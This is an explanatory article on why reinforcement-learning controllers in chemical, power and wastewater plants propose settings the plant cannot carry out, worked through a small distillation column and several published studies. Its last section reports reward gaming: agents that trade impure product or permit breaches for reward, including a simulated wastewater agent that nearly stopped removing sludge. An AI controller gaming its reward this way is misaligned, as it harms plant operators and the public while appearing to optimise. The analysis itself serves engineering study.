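# Infeasible operating proposals from reinforcement-learning controllers in industrial plants

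## What a learning controller proposes, and when a plant cannot carry it out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers can use it to choose the temperatures, flows and pressures at which chemical plants, power stations, waterworks and cooling plants run. The program is called an agent or controller, and its proposal is the set of values it suggests at one decision, before anyone checks or applies them. Some proposals are infeasible, meaning that the plant cannot carry them out or could do so only by breaking a limit. For example, a valve may already be fully open, two settings may conflict, a permit may forbid the result, or the operator on shift might have to adjust a gas flow every five minutes through the night.

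### The layers of control in a plant

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel, and steam heats the liquid at the bottom. Vapour rises through a stack of trays while liquid runs down over them, and the component that boils more easily collects at the top. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and valves and pumps change them.

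A control loop sits between a sensor and a valve. It compares a measurement with a target value, the set point, and moves the valve to reduce the difference. If the set point for steam is 14 tonnes an hour (t/h) and the meter reads 13, the loop opens the steam valve slightly. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID controllers dominate at this level. The letters stand for the three quantities that determine the valve movement: the present error (proportional), the running sum of past errors (integral) and how fast the error is changing (derivative).

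A plant runs its many such loops together through a distributed control system, a network of control units, input and output modules, and operators' screens. The people in the control room supervise the process rather than steer it by hand. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes this supervision in chemical plants and refineries as watching the process and issuing control actions within the plant's written regulations.

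An interlock is an independent automatic function that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a small simulated plant with all of these parts: a reactor that feeds a ten-tray column, with eight control loops, 22 alarms and eleven interlocks. The column normally runs at 1.0 bar. If its pressure reaches 1.35 bar, one interlock stops the feed, the reactor heating and the steam and commands full cooling water, regardless of what the loops or the operator are requesting. Language models ran this plant, not reinforcement-learning programs, but either kind of agent would face the same equipment.

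Many plants also have a layer above the loops that calculates the set points. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layers. At the top, an optimiser picks the most profitable steady operating point every few hours or days. Below it, model predictive control (MPC) steers the plant towards that point, and the loops carry out its instructions within seconds. At each step, MPC uses the latest measurements and a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effect of different sequences of inputs. It picks the sequence that stays nearest the target without crossing any limit in the problem, applies only the first input, then measures again and repeats the calculation. An engineer can read the limits directly from the equations, but because they apply to the model's predictions, they hold in the real plant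 only as far as the model is right.

### What the agent learns, and where it acts

Reinforcement learning describes the same task in different terms. The state is the condition of the plant at the moment of decision: temperatures, flows, concentrations. An action is a choice of settings. The reward is a number that comes back after each action, usually profit or energy saved minus penalties for bad results. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, often a neural network, and training changes the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

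r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at decision t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bloor and colleagues write the problem as minimising a cost, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.

They illustrate it with a process reduced to a small grid of temperatures and concentrations. From a cell with medium temperature the agent chooses high coolant flow. In 90% of cases the temperature drops to low; in the other 10% a disturbance leaves it where it was. An MPC engineer would need a model that contained this behaviour. The agent can do without one, because it tries the action many times and learns from what follows. That is attractive for plants whose equations nobody has written down, but it also opens the door to infeasible proposals. If a limit shows up neither in the list of permitted actions nor in the rewards that the agent collects,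 it leaves no trace in the policy. (Some training methods carry limits as separate constraints.)

An agent could replace a control loop and move a valve directly. In a working plant, it will usually sit above the loops and send set points to them or to MPC, because the loops already respond within seconds and operators know how to take over from them. At the loop level, many of the methods that Bloor and colleagues review augment a PID controller instead of replacing it, for example by tuning it. In research on agents above the loops, the agents adjust set points as electricity prices or demand change. In one such design, the agent chooses the economic schedule and MPC enforces the limits.

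A controller's proposal passes through several stages before it changes a flow in the plant. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), the supervisor is again a language model and the column is simulated. Every five minutes the model writes target purities for the top and bottom products. A rate limiter slows the change, and only the layer below moves the actuators. Vyas and Mercangöz keep four separate values for every plant input: what the loop requests, the command after the supervisor intervenes, the command after the interlocks act, and what the equipment delivers. An agent's request can differ from what the equipment delivers for several reasons, and that difference accounts for much of the trouble with infeasible proposals.

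In advisory mode, the agent recommends settings and an operator decides what to enter, while in closed loop the agent sends its settings directly to the control system. Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control*, a trade-press article that relays a vendor's account and does not mention reinforcement learning, describes a typical advisory case. The software suggests a limit of 250 on reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of a column, and the operator changes it to 240 before accepting. This proposal is a limit rather than a single setting, and some agents likewise propose an operating range, with a lower and an upper limit for each setting.

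### The feasible set of a small column

The feasible set contains every combination of settings that the plant, in its present condition, can reach and hold without breaking a limit. A proposal outside this set is infeasible, as is a proposed range that includes any point outside it.

Two kinds of limit determine whether a plant can carry out a proposal. An action constraint limits the settings themselves. Bloor and colleagues write it as u ∈ U(x), meaning that the settings u must belong to a permitted set U, which may depend on the plant's state x. A program can check this exactly before it sends anything to the plant. An outcome constraint applies to what happens afterwards, such as the purity of a product or the temperature of a reactor. Because a program can only predict these outcomes, Bloor and colleagues require the state to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ, where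 δ is a small tolerated risk.

An invented column with two settings makes this concrete. The agent chooses the feed F, between 60 and 100 t/h, and the steam S, between 8 and 20 t/h. Both ranges are action constraints. Two outcome constraints apply as well, and simple formulas predict them:

- The product is pure enough only if S is at least 0.15F.
- The column avoids flooding only if F + 4S is at most 160. In a flooded column the rising vapour holds liquid up, the trays fill, and separation fails.

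Steam can change by no more than 0.5 t/h in five minutes. The agent decides every 15 minutes, so steam can change by up to 1.5 t/h between decisions. To keep the example simple, feed can change instantly. In a real column, both outcome limits would be curved and would shift with pressure and feed composition.

| Feed F (t/h) | Least steam for purity | Most steam before flooding | Steam that satisfies every limit |
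|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 25 | 9 to 20 |
| 70 | 10.5 | 22.5 | 10.5 to 20 |
| 80 | 12 | 20 | 12 to 20 |
| 90 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 to 17.5 |
| 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 only |

Now suppose the agent proposes a feed of 100 and steam of 20. Each value is within its own range, and the steam exceeds the 15 needed for purity. But F + 4S is 180, above the limit of 160, so the column floods. With steam at 20, the feed could be at most 80. Keeping the feed at 100 would require steam of exactly 15, which no real valve can hold. Only 56% of the pairs within the two ranges also satisfy the purity and flooding limits, and that figure does not account for how quickly the column can reach them.

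### Why proposals fail

**Equipment limits.** If the agent proposes a steam flow of 22 t/h but the valve can pass only 20 t/h, the plant gets 20. This is easy to catch when the limit is a design figure, but harder when the equipment has degraded. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a fault in which the reactor outlet valve can pass only 20% of its design flow. The level controller may keep commanding a larger opening, but the flow does not rise to match.

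**Some settings conflict with each other**, such as a feed of 100 with steam of 20. In Rosenthal's column, a simple rule rejects any pair of targets in which the top product is not richer in the lighter component than the bottom product, because those targets would require the column to separate backwards. That is the crudest conflict, and most are harder to see. Control engineers use an index to measure how much two control loops interfere with each other, with 1 meaning no interference. The index is about 36 for this column, a standard research benchmark, so the target for one end cannot sensibly be chosen without considering the target for the other.

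**Too fast a change.** Suppose the column is running at feed 80 and steam 14, and the agent proposes steam of 18. That is a good operating point, but it takes 40 minutes to reach, and by the next decision the steam has only risen to 15.5. If the agent then proposes a different value, the column never reaches 18. A worse case starts at feed 60 and steam 10, with a proposal of feed 100 and steam 15. Both points satisfy the purity and flooding limits, but the feed jumps immediately while the steam takes 50 minutes to rise, and the product is below its purity limit throughout that time. The operator would have to raise the feed in stages, because the steam can support a feed of only about 77 t/h after 15 minutes and about 87 t/h after 30.

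A plant also needs time to settle once the valves have moved. Vyas and Mercangöz measured settling times of 8 to 33 minutes for their eight loops, with reactor pressure the slowest. An agent that revised the pressure set point every 15 minutes would change it again before the plant had finished responding to the previous change.

**Quality, permit and safety limits.** In these cases the equipment can do exactly what the agent proposes, but the result is unacceptable. At a feed of 80, the plant can easily deliver 10 t/h of steam, but meeting the purity requirement takes 12 t/h. A power station may be able to burn fuel in a way that its emissions permit forbids. Vyas and Mercangöz let an operator or agent request any column pressure from 0.90 to 1.12 bar in their simulated plant, but they note that a request within this range is not guaranteed to be safe, because the plant may still drift towards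 an interlock on the way to the new pressure.

**Unavailable equipment or wrong mode.** A recommendation to increase reflux cannot be carried out while the reflux pump has tripped and nobody has started the standby. A new set point has no effect on a loop that an operator has switched to manual. Some of the checks that Vyas and Mercangöz test reject all set-point changes once the plant has tripped and is in emergency mode. The definition of the feasible set refers to the plant's present condition because a proposal that worked yesterday can be infeasible today. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's twenty fault scenarios, all four involving lost cooling in the condenser, none of the single supervisory actions they evaluated led to a feasible recovery.

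A controller can recommend more changes than an operator has time to make. *Tailored Recommendation for Process Control* (2025), a US patent application, gives the example of alternately raising and lowering an oxygen flow every five minutes. That is 96 changes in an eight-hour shift, for one of the many flows an operator looks after. The sequence might be feasible in closed loop, though hard on the valve. In advisory mode, an operator could not keep up, and the agent could not learn this from the physics of the plant.

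The application also claims that current optimisation methods "can frequently generate" set points that are infeasible or that an operator is physically unable to implement. Its other example is a production rate beyond the capacity of the machinery or the staff. It offers no data to support "frequently", and an applicant has an interest in describing existing methods as deficient. The claim also concerns optimisers in general, not reinforcement learning in particular. It is decent evidence that people who build such tools have met the problem, but it can't reliably show how often the problem occurs.

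### Infeasible is a wider term than unsafe

An unsafe proposal could injure people, damage equipment or release something harmful, but many infeasible proposals would do none of these. Suppose the agent proposes a feed of 60 and steam of 22. The control system cuts the steam to 20, F + 4S comes to 140, and the product is pure, so the result is safe. The proposal was still useless as made. The plant does not gain the profit the agent expected from the last two tonnes of steam, and anyone who later reads the log of requests without the log of flows will credit the result to a setting the column never had. In advisory mode, operators who keep seeing recommendations they cannot follow will probably stop reading them, including the good ones.

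The opposite case is more dangerous because the control system accepts the command. Vyas and Mercangöz first check that each command has a known type, a known target and a value within range, but they warn that a command can pass this check and still bring a shutdown closer. Feed 100 with steam 20 would pass. If the column starts at feed 100 and steam 15, exactly on the flooding limit of F + 4S = 160, the steam loop raises steam towards its new set point as it should, and within five minutes F + 4S reaches 162.

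## Why a recommended operating range can fail when each limit looks attainable

When an agent recommends a range for each setting instead of a single value, operators can run the plant anywhere within those ranges. This suits a control room better because operators can respond to small disturbances without going back to the agent. But ranges are much harder for the plant to meet, because it must be able to run at every combination of settings within them, including combinations nobody considered when setting the limits.

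Suppose the agent in the column example recommends a feed of 60 to 100 t/h and steam of 9 to 20 t/h. An engineer who checks one setting at a time will find nothing wrong. With steam at 15 t/h, the column meets the purity and flooding limits at every feed from 60 to 100. With feed at 60 t/h, it meets them at every steam flow from 9 to 20. But the range also permits a feed of 100 t/h with steam of 9, when the column needs 15 to meet the purity limit, or with steam of 20, when the column floods.

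On a chart of feed against steam, the four limits enclose a rectangle with an area of 40 × 11 = 440. The feasible area inside it is 270. Feeds up to 80 account for 190 of this area, and higher feeds, where flooding lowers the maximum steam, account for the rest. The column cannot run in the remaining 170, about 39% of the rectangle.

### The condition that a range must meet

Engineers describe such a range as a box with a centre μ and half-widths Δ, one of each per setting. The box contains every combination x for which μ − Δ ≤ x ≤ μ + Δ. Here the centre is feed 80 and steam 14.5, and the half-widths are 20 and 5.5. Yewale and Benyahia (2026), in *Identification and Self-optimization of Robust Nominal Operating Ranges Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, require that

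P(C(x, θ) ≤ 0) ≥ α for every x in the box.

C(x, θ) ≤ 0 means that the settings x break no limit, θ stands for properties of the process that nobody knows exactly, and α is the required probability, for example 0.95.

When the limits are straight lines and θ is known, an exact test takes a few seconds. *R-Function Representation and Composition for Flexibility Analysis and Robust Design Spaces* (Kucherenko, Pistikopoulos and Lamakani, 2026) uses it for uncertain operating conditions, and the arithmetic is the same for settings. The worst value of a limit anywhere in the box is its value at the centre plus each half-width multiplied by the size of its coefficient. For flooding, F + 4S is 138 at the centre, and adding 20 and 4 × 5.5 gives 180, which exceeds the limit of 160. For purity, the steam shortfall 0.15F − S is −2.5 at the centre, and adding 3 and 5.5 gives 6, so the column is 6 t/h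 short of steam in the worst corner. The centre passes both limits comfortably, so checking only the midpoint would have missed the problem.

A recommended range is harder to check when the limits are curved. If the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two feasible points stays inside it, an engineer only has to check the corners of the range, where every setting is at its minimum or maximum. Two settings give four corners, and ten give 1,024. If the set is not convex, a point inside the range can be infeasible even when every corner is feasible.

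The probability in Yewale and Benyahia's condition applies to each point separately, so the risk across several points can be higher. Suppose one possible model error, with a probability of 5%, would cause flooding at one corner, and a different error, also with a probability of 5%, would cause impure product at another. Both corners satisfy α = 0.95, but an operator who uses both faces a risk of nearly 10% that one of them fails. If θ stays constant from day to day, the 5% is the chance that a setting fails every time it is used, rather than the share of hours in which it fails.

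The flexibility index is an established test that is easily confused with the stricter test above. It measures how far conditions can vary before a plant can no longer run, and *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1985 paper by Swaney and Grossmann. Kucherenko and colleagues explain that the index assumes somebody may readjust the remaining settings after seeing the conditions. If feed is the condition and steam is the adjustment, the column passes from 60 to 100, because every feed in that range has some steam flow that works, though at 100 it works only in theory. Two independent ranges on an operator's screen include no instruction to move the steam with the feed, so the stricter test is the right one there.

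### The largest box that the column can run

As the feed rises, the minimum steam needed for purity increases and the maximum allowed before flooding decreases. Keeping the lower feed limit at 60 therefore doesn't narrow the steam range, so only the upper feed limit has to be chosen. The steam range must then meet both requirements at that upper limit.

| Highest feed allowed (t/h) | Steam range (t/h) | Width of steam range | Area of box |
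|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10.5 to 20 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 80 | 12 to 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 90 | 13.5 to 17.5 | 4 | 120 |
| 95 | 14.25 to 16.25 | 2 | 70 |
| 100 | 15 only | 0 | 0 |

Raising the highest feed, b, enlarges the box up to b = 80, because each extra tonne narrows the steam range by only 0.15 t/h. Above 80, flooding also lowers the top of the steam range, so each extra tonne narrows it by 0.4 t/h. The area is then (b − 60)(40 − 0.4b), and its slope, 64 − 0.8b, is zero at b = 80 and negative beyond. The largest box therefore covers feeds of 60 to 80 and steam of 12 to 20, with an area of 160.

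Inside this box, the operator can raise the feed from 60 to 80 at once and let the slow steam valve catch up, because every combination of feed and steam along the way is also in the box.

The range excludes 41% of the feasible set. It rules out every feed above 80, although the column can run at 90 with steam between 13.5 and 17.5. At a feed of 60, it requires at least 12 t/h of steam, a third more than the 9 needed for purity. Using the formulas S ≥ 0.15F and F + 4S ≤ 160 instead would recover all of this, but a person or a program would then have to recalculate the limits at each change.

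The largest box isn't always the best one either. Allowing feeds up to 90 shrinks the area by a quarter but widens the feed range by half, and a plant paid by the tonne might well prefer that. At the column's highest feed, there is no room for variation. *A model-based approach towards accelerated process development*, a 2022 case study, found the same trade-off in chromatography, a method of separating dissolved substances. It compared two operating points, and the more productive one had a 24% smaller acceptable operating region.

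### Design spaces in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have had to deal with combined ranges for years because regulators approve them. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes an international guideline, Q8(R2), that distinguishes proven acceptable ranges from design spaces. A proven acceptable range covers the values of one setting that give good product while the other settings stay constant. A design space is a combination of material properties and settings, with their interactions, that a company has shown to assure quality. Under the guideline, combining proven acceptable ranges does not produce a design space. The column's 60 to 100 and 9 to 20 are proven acceptable ranges in this sense, and the faulty proposal came from combining them.

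An illustration in the guideline shows the same problem. Two settings of a granulation step, which turns powder into larger grains, affect how fast a tablet dissolves. When the first setting is 46, the second can go from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first can go from 43 to 54. Every combination works if the first setting stays between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1, but this smaller box covers 60% of the area that the two separate ranges would enclose. The guideline allows a company to choose the smaller box because it is simpler to operate.

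*Questions and answers* (2017), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), lets companies handle interacting settings in two ways. They can put the settings into a design space, or give one setting a range and keep the others at their targets, apart from normal variation. In the column, the second option would mean holding steam at 15, give or take 0.3, and letting the feed vary from 60 to 98. That box has a tiny area but allows nearly the whole feed range.

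EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's trade association, objected that companies might in effect have to register a design space, which the international guidelines treat as optional. The dispute is about what a company must file, and the settings interact regardless of what it files.

### Training an agent to find the box

With two straight-line limits, finding the largest box takes a few lines of algebra. It becomes hard when the limits curve, the process constants are uncertain, and each candidate box needs many model runs to check. Yewale and Benyahia trained a reinforcement-learning agent to do this for a tablet process. Lubricant helps the press eject the tablet but weakens it, and pressing harder restores only part of the strength. One setting is the extent of lubrication, k. The other is the solid fraction, the share of the tablet's volume that is not pores. The model for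 tablet strength is

σ = σ₀[(1 − β) + β·exp(−γk)]

where σ₀ is the strength without lubrication, β is the share of it that lubrication can remove, and γ sets how quickly that happens. Both σ₀ and β depend on the solid fraction, and the model contains five uncertain constants in all.

*Robust pharmaceutical tableting process through combined probabilistic design space and flexibility analysis* (Yewale, Yuan and Benyahia, 2025) mapped the region that produces good tablets. The 2026 study takes this region as given, so the agent did not have to find it. The study uses a required probability of 95%. The region is irregular and not convex, so checking only the corners of a proposed operating range would not be enough.

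The agent's state consists of the centre and half-widths of the current box, four numbers in this case. Its action is a change to any of them, so it can shift the box, stretch it or shrink it. After each step it receives the reward

R = w₁V − w₂I − w₃d

V is the area of the box. I is 1 if the box breaks the probability condition and 0 otherwise. The last term, d, penalises a box for lying close to the edge of the region. An episode (one training attempt) ends immediately if the centre of the box starts outside the region or moves out of it, or if any part of the box crosses the boundary. Yewale and Benyahia trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

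The reward rose quickly early in training and then levelled off. Boxes that started from random places in the region ended up near the same centre. Repeated training runs produced nearly the same box, which lay inside the region with a visible margin. Randomly placed boxes often crossed the boundary or were smaller than necessary. Yewale and Benyahia conclude that the agent finds a nearly maximal range with far fewer feasibility checks than a grid search or random sampling.

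The first half of the result, that the agent learned to place a sensible box in a known region, is credible. The claims about size and efficiency are harder to assess because the text gives neither the number of checks for each method nor the area of the true largest box. A fine grid search could have supplied that area as a benchmark, since there are only four numbers to choose. Nearly identical boxes from repeated runs show that training is repeatable, but the runs could all settle on the same box that is somewhat too small. The penalty for approaching the edge is designed to push them toward smaller boxes.

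The study also leaves out most of what makes a recommended range fail in a plant. It covers only two settings, and Yewale and Benyahia leave larger problems to future work. They set the three weights by trial and error and worked entirely in simulation, without a tablet press or operators. Most importantly, the recommended range can only be as good as the design space map it is based on. EMA and the FDA note in their joint *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* that companies typically develop early design spaces from laboratory or pilot experiments, and that confidence in them at commercial scale varies.

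The abbreviation NOR can also cause confusion because it stands for two terms with nearly opposite purposes. Yewale and Benyahia call their box a *nominal* operating range and make it as large as they can. EMA's *normal* operating range describes the variation around a target that a plant can't fully control, and doesn't allow for deliberate changes to the settings. A European regulator would probably treat the agent's box as a design space and ask for the evidence a design space requires.

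### Ranges that are too narrow

A box that is too wide contains points that the plant cannot run, but a range can also be too narrow to hold. Suppose the agent recommends steam of 15.4 to 15.6 t/h at a feed of 90. Those values are in the middle of the feasible range. But if the flow normally varies by 0.3 t/h, it will keep leaving the band while the product stays good, and the operator will have to keep correcting it to meet a limit that serves no purpose. EMA asks companies to present normal operating ranges as what is practically achievable, and that is a reasonable test for an agent's ranges too.

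The operating range needs a margin at its edges to allow for meter error. The largest box for the column touches the purity limit at feed 80 and steam 12, and the flooding limit at feed 80 and steam 20. If the feed meter can be wrong by 1 t/h and the steam meter by 0.3, the range on the operator's screen has to shrink to 61 to 79 for feed and 12.3 to 19.7 for steam, which reduces the box's area from 160 to 133.

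The underlying control loops also use up some of the margin. An operator at feed 80 who lowers the steam set point from 14 to 12 has stayed within the largest box, but if the flow dips to 11.7 before settling, the product is briefly short of steam. Whoever sets the limits needs to know how far the measured flow strays from its set point during a change, which a steady-state calculation does not show.

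Narrow ranges cause more trouble when they apply to results, such as temperatures and purities, because a plant often has more results to control than valves to control them. Lima and Georgakis (2007), in *On the Operability of High-Order Multivariable Non-Square Systems*, work out the tightest ranges that a plant can hold. The approach, called operability analysis, uses a steady-state model to calculate which results the plant can reach, given the range of each input and the expected size of a disturbance.

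Lima and Georgakis's smallest example has one input and two results, all in scaled units. Raising the input by 1 raises the results by 1.41 and 0.66. A disturbance of 1 moves the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4 in the opposite direction. Moving the input to bring the first result back to zero leaves the second 0.68 off. Moving it the other way corrects the second but leaves the first 1.45 off. Splitting the error equally leaves each about 0.46 off at best. If an agent recommended keeping both within ±0.05, the plant could not do it, even though it can hold either one alone at zero. Lima and Georgakis also analysed a dryer model from DuPont in which one of the four results responds to neither input. The disturbance moves that result by about ±0.17, and no controller can reduce this.

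With a set of ranges like this, MPC's optimisation problem may have no solution. According to Lima and Georgakis, engineers then either let the controller exceed some limits under certain conditions or widen the ranges, and looser control costs money because the most profitable operating point often lies at the edge of the acceptable region. Campher (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Predictive Controller Constraint Handling*, found that commercial MPC packages did not check limits against the process model. Vendors may have added such checks in the fifteen years since.

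Campher describes an operability index that makes such a check easy to report. It is the volume of desired results that the plant can achieve divided by the volume of all desired results. The same ratio for the column's first range of settings is 270/440, or 0.61. A range that operators may use freely needs a value of 1, because even at 0.99 the missing 1% could be the corner where the plant makes the most money, and operators would have good reason to go there.

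### Ranges that go out of date

The feasible set changes with the feed, the weather and the condition of the equipment. Suppose fouling on the trays lowers the column's flooding limit from 160 to 150. About 8% of the original largest box is now infeasible, including the corner at feed 80 and steam 20. The new largest box covers feed from 60 to 76.9 and steam from 11.5 to 18.3, with an area of 114.

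A feed that is harder to separate affects the opposite corner of the box. If purity now takes 0.17 t/h of steam per tonne of feed instead of 0.15, a feed of 80 needs 13.6 t/h of steam, so 12 is too little. Less than 5% of the box fails, but an operator who wants full output for the least steam will run in that part.

Engineers can recalculate the ranges when conditions change. Costa, Rezende and Sencio (2021), in *Fault-tolerant control and interval operability for non-square faulty systems*, work out which output ranges remain feasible when a valve or other actuator sticks. Wedemeyer and colleagues train a model on past data to predict which conditions are likely in a given context, then test whether the system can operate under them. This improved schedules in a simulated power system, but in a simpler example they found no general rule that sets of conditions learned from data, or tailored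 to a forecast, do better than simple box-shaped ones.

Both approaches depend on someone noticing the change, but fouling builds up slowly and the plant may have no meter for it. Until somebody updates the flooding limit, a recalculation will return the same ranges as before, 60 to 80 and 12 to 20.

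## How the reward makes unworkable settings look best

During training, an agent usually learns about a limit by losing reward when it breaks one. If breaking the limit gains more than it loses, the agent learns to break it. Suppose an engineer trains the column agent on profit. Each t/h of feed earns 10, each t/h of steam costs 20, and each t/h of steam short of the purity limit costs a penalty of 15. The reward for one decision is

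R = 10F − 20S − 15 × max(0, 0.15F − S)

The last term is zero when the product is pure enough.

The best feasible point is a feed of 100 with steam of 15. The feed earns 1,000 and the steam costs 300, so R is 700. If the agent cuts the steam to 8 t/h, the bottom of its range, the steam costs only 160. The shortfall of 7 t/h adds a penalty of 105, and R rises to 735. A perfectly trained agent would therefore propose about half the steam that the column needs. The engineer meant the penalty to rule out impure product, but it is only 15 for each t/h of missing steam, while leaving out that steam saves 20.

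### The penalty at which the agent obeys

Cutting steam by 1 t/h saves 20 but adds 1 t/h of shortfall. The agent therefore meets the purity limit only if the penalty weight, the charge for each t/h of shortfall, is above 20.

| Penalty weight | Reward at feed 100, steam 8 | Reward at feed 100, steam 15 | Agent's choice of steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 700 | 8 |
| 15 | 735 | 700 | 8 |
| 20 | 700 | 700 | no preference |
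| 25 | 665 | 700 | 15 |

Economists call this threshold the shadow price of the limit, which is the extra profit from relaxing the limit by one unit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a work on agents that follow norms, advises against penalties because an agent with no ceiling on its reward might always find a breach that gains more than the penalty takes away. It keeps a separate estimate of violations instead. The column's reward has a ceiling because feed stops at 100, so some finite penalty weight is enough. In a real plant, though, engineers can't look that weight up in a table.

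The threshold also changes with prices. If the price of steam rises to 30, so does the threshold, and an agent trained on the new price with a weight of 25 will again propose 8 t/h.

The shape of the penalty matters as much as its size. With a flat penalty of 100 for any breach, steam of 8 gives a reward of 740, compared with 700 for the feasible setting. Because the penalty doesn't grow with the breach, the agent has no incentive to keep the breach small. A penalty on the square of the shortfall does grow, but it is close to zero for small breaches, so a small breach still increases the reward. With a weight of 15, the reward is highest at a shortfall of 0.67 t/h. A weight of 100 reduces this shortfall to 0.1 t/h, but no weight brings it to zero.

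Discounting also reduces the effect of a late penalty. Suppose the laboratory reports purity ten decisions after the steam change, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The penalty is then multiplied by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, and the threshold rises from 20 to about 33. If the training episode ends before the result arrives, the controller receives no penalty for the breach.

Even a weight above the threshold doesn't keep the product pure when the steam flow fluctuates. Suppose the feed is fixed at 90, where purity needs 13.5 t/h of steam, and the flow varies uniformly within 0.3 t/h of its set point. Raising the set point lowers the reward by 20 per t/h all the time but reduces the penalty only while the steam is short. The two effects balance when the steam is short for a fraction 20/w of the time, where w is the penalty weight. That fraction is 80% at a weight of 25 and falls to 5% only at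 a weight of 400. The shortfalls are small, but an agent that "obeys" the purity limit on average can still violate it slightly for most of the day. Bloor and colleagues warn in their survey that meeting limits only in expectation is typically not enough for engineering systems.

### A wastewater plant that stopped removing sludge

The same trade-off appeared in a simulated wastewater plant. In *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1, a standard test plant for comparing controllers. (WRRF stands for water resource recovery facility, a US term for a wastewater plant.) Bacteria in a five-zone reactor consume the pollutants, and a settling tank separates the bacterial sludge from the treated water. Pumps return most of the sludge to the reactor and remove the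 rest as waste.

Croll and colleagues used the benchmark's cost function, with variations, as the reward. This function adds the costs of aeration, mixing, pumping and sludge disposal to a charge for the mass of pollutants the plant discharges. The benchmark also sets limits on the treated water, and a plant can pay the pollution charge and still exceed them.

Croll and colleagues began with four common algorithms and a single task, choosing the oxygen set point for the last three zones. Agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) met the discharge limits, while those trained with deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation did not. TD3 did best, so the team gave its agents more settings to control.

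| What the TD3 agent controlled | Cost reduction against benchmark control | Discharge limits met? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen set point only | 1.8% | Yes |
| Seven settings | 8.1% | Yes |
| A wider set that included sludge removal | 11.5% | No |

In the last case, the agent almost stopped removing sludge. Sludge disposal was the largest item in the cost function, and paying for the extra pollution was cheaper. Croll and colleagues say the agent correctly identified the largest cost, but the cost function may have undervalued pollution. A plant with a discharge permit therefore could not achieve the increase in savings from 8.1% to 11.5%.

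Two journal papers on the same work give figures that are easy to confuse with these. *Systematic Performance Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Applied to Wastewater Treatment* (2023) reports that TD3 cut the energy used for aeration and pumping, not the total cost, by 14.3%. It also lists A2C among three algorithms that generally performed poorly. In *Unified control of diverse actions in a wastewater treatment activated sludge system* (2024), the seven-setting agent improves on the benchmark by 8.3%, worth $40,200 a year after the cost of additional sensors. The same paper says that control of waste sludge "remains a challenge".

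More recent wastewater studies use more detailed rewards. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026), agents choose daily doses of an iron salt, which removes phosphorus, and a polymer that makes fine particles clump together. The agents trained on a model built from 227 records of a plant in northern China. The reward starts at 100 and falls with each pollutant and each unit of chemical. Under abnormal conditions, extra penalties apply in steps to discourage agents from accepting slight non-compliance to use less chemical.

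The formula still allows that trade. The discharge limit for phosphorus is 0.5 mg/L, but no term in the reward changes at 0.5. Each mg/L of phosphorus subtracts 3 points and each unit of iron salt subtracts 5, so saving one unit of iron salt offsets the penalty for an extra 1.7 mg/L of phosphorus, more than three times the limit. A 10-point bonus for staying below 0.25 mg/L favors lower phosphorus, but it has no effect above that level. The bonus was meant to prevent near-zero dosing, but it also requires only that the iron dose be greater than zero, so a trace of iron earns all 10 points on a day when phosphorus would be low anyway.

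The two best agents converged on low doses and had reward scores of about 70, against 61 for the proportional dosing rule used in practice. The higher scores could reflect cleaner water, less chemical or more bonuses, so they don't show on their own that the plant would meet its permit more often.

Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, rewarded an agent for producing biogas from digesters, heated tanks in which bacteria break down sludge. The main part of the reward was the day's biogas, measured in standard deviations from its average, minus 2 whenever acidity readings indicated instability. An action that raised biogas by more than two standard deviations would therefore increase the reward even if it triggered the penalty, which was the same for mild and severe instability. Training also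 treated each day as the end of the task, so the reward did not include biogas lost over the following weeks in a soured digester, and the fixed penalty had to account for all of that loss.

The full reward has other terms, including one for smooth feeding, and the training method kept the agent close to past operation. Yunus and colleagues estimated a 2.7% gain in biogas from a year of plant records, without running the agent on the plant. They put the probability of any gain at only 0.524.

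### Settings that jump up and down

In Croll and colleagues' first test, the A2C agent met the discharge limits, but they judged its proposals impractical. Its oxygen set point tended to alternate between very low and very high values, which would wear out the equipment. The TD3 agent, given the same task, behaved much like an established method that adjusts the air supply according to the measured ammonia. The benchmark's cost function counts the energy used to supply air but not changes in the supply, so the usable controller differed from the unusable one only in its algorithm.

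The column shows how a reward can fail to account for limits on how fast a plant can change. Suppose the feed is 80, a difficult mixture needs 16 t/h of steam, and the product tank blends the output so that only the average matters. Steady steam of 16 earns 800 − 320 = 480 per decision. Alternating between 12 and 20 also averages 480, so the reward does not favour the steady setting. But alternating requires a change of 8 t/h per decision, and the steam can move by only 1.5. If the flow starts at 12, it alternates between 12 and 13.5, so it never reaches the 16 t/h the column needs, and the valve reverses 96 times a day.

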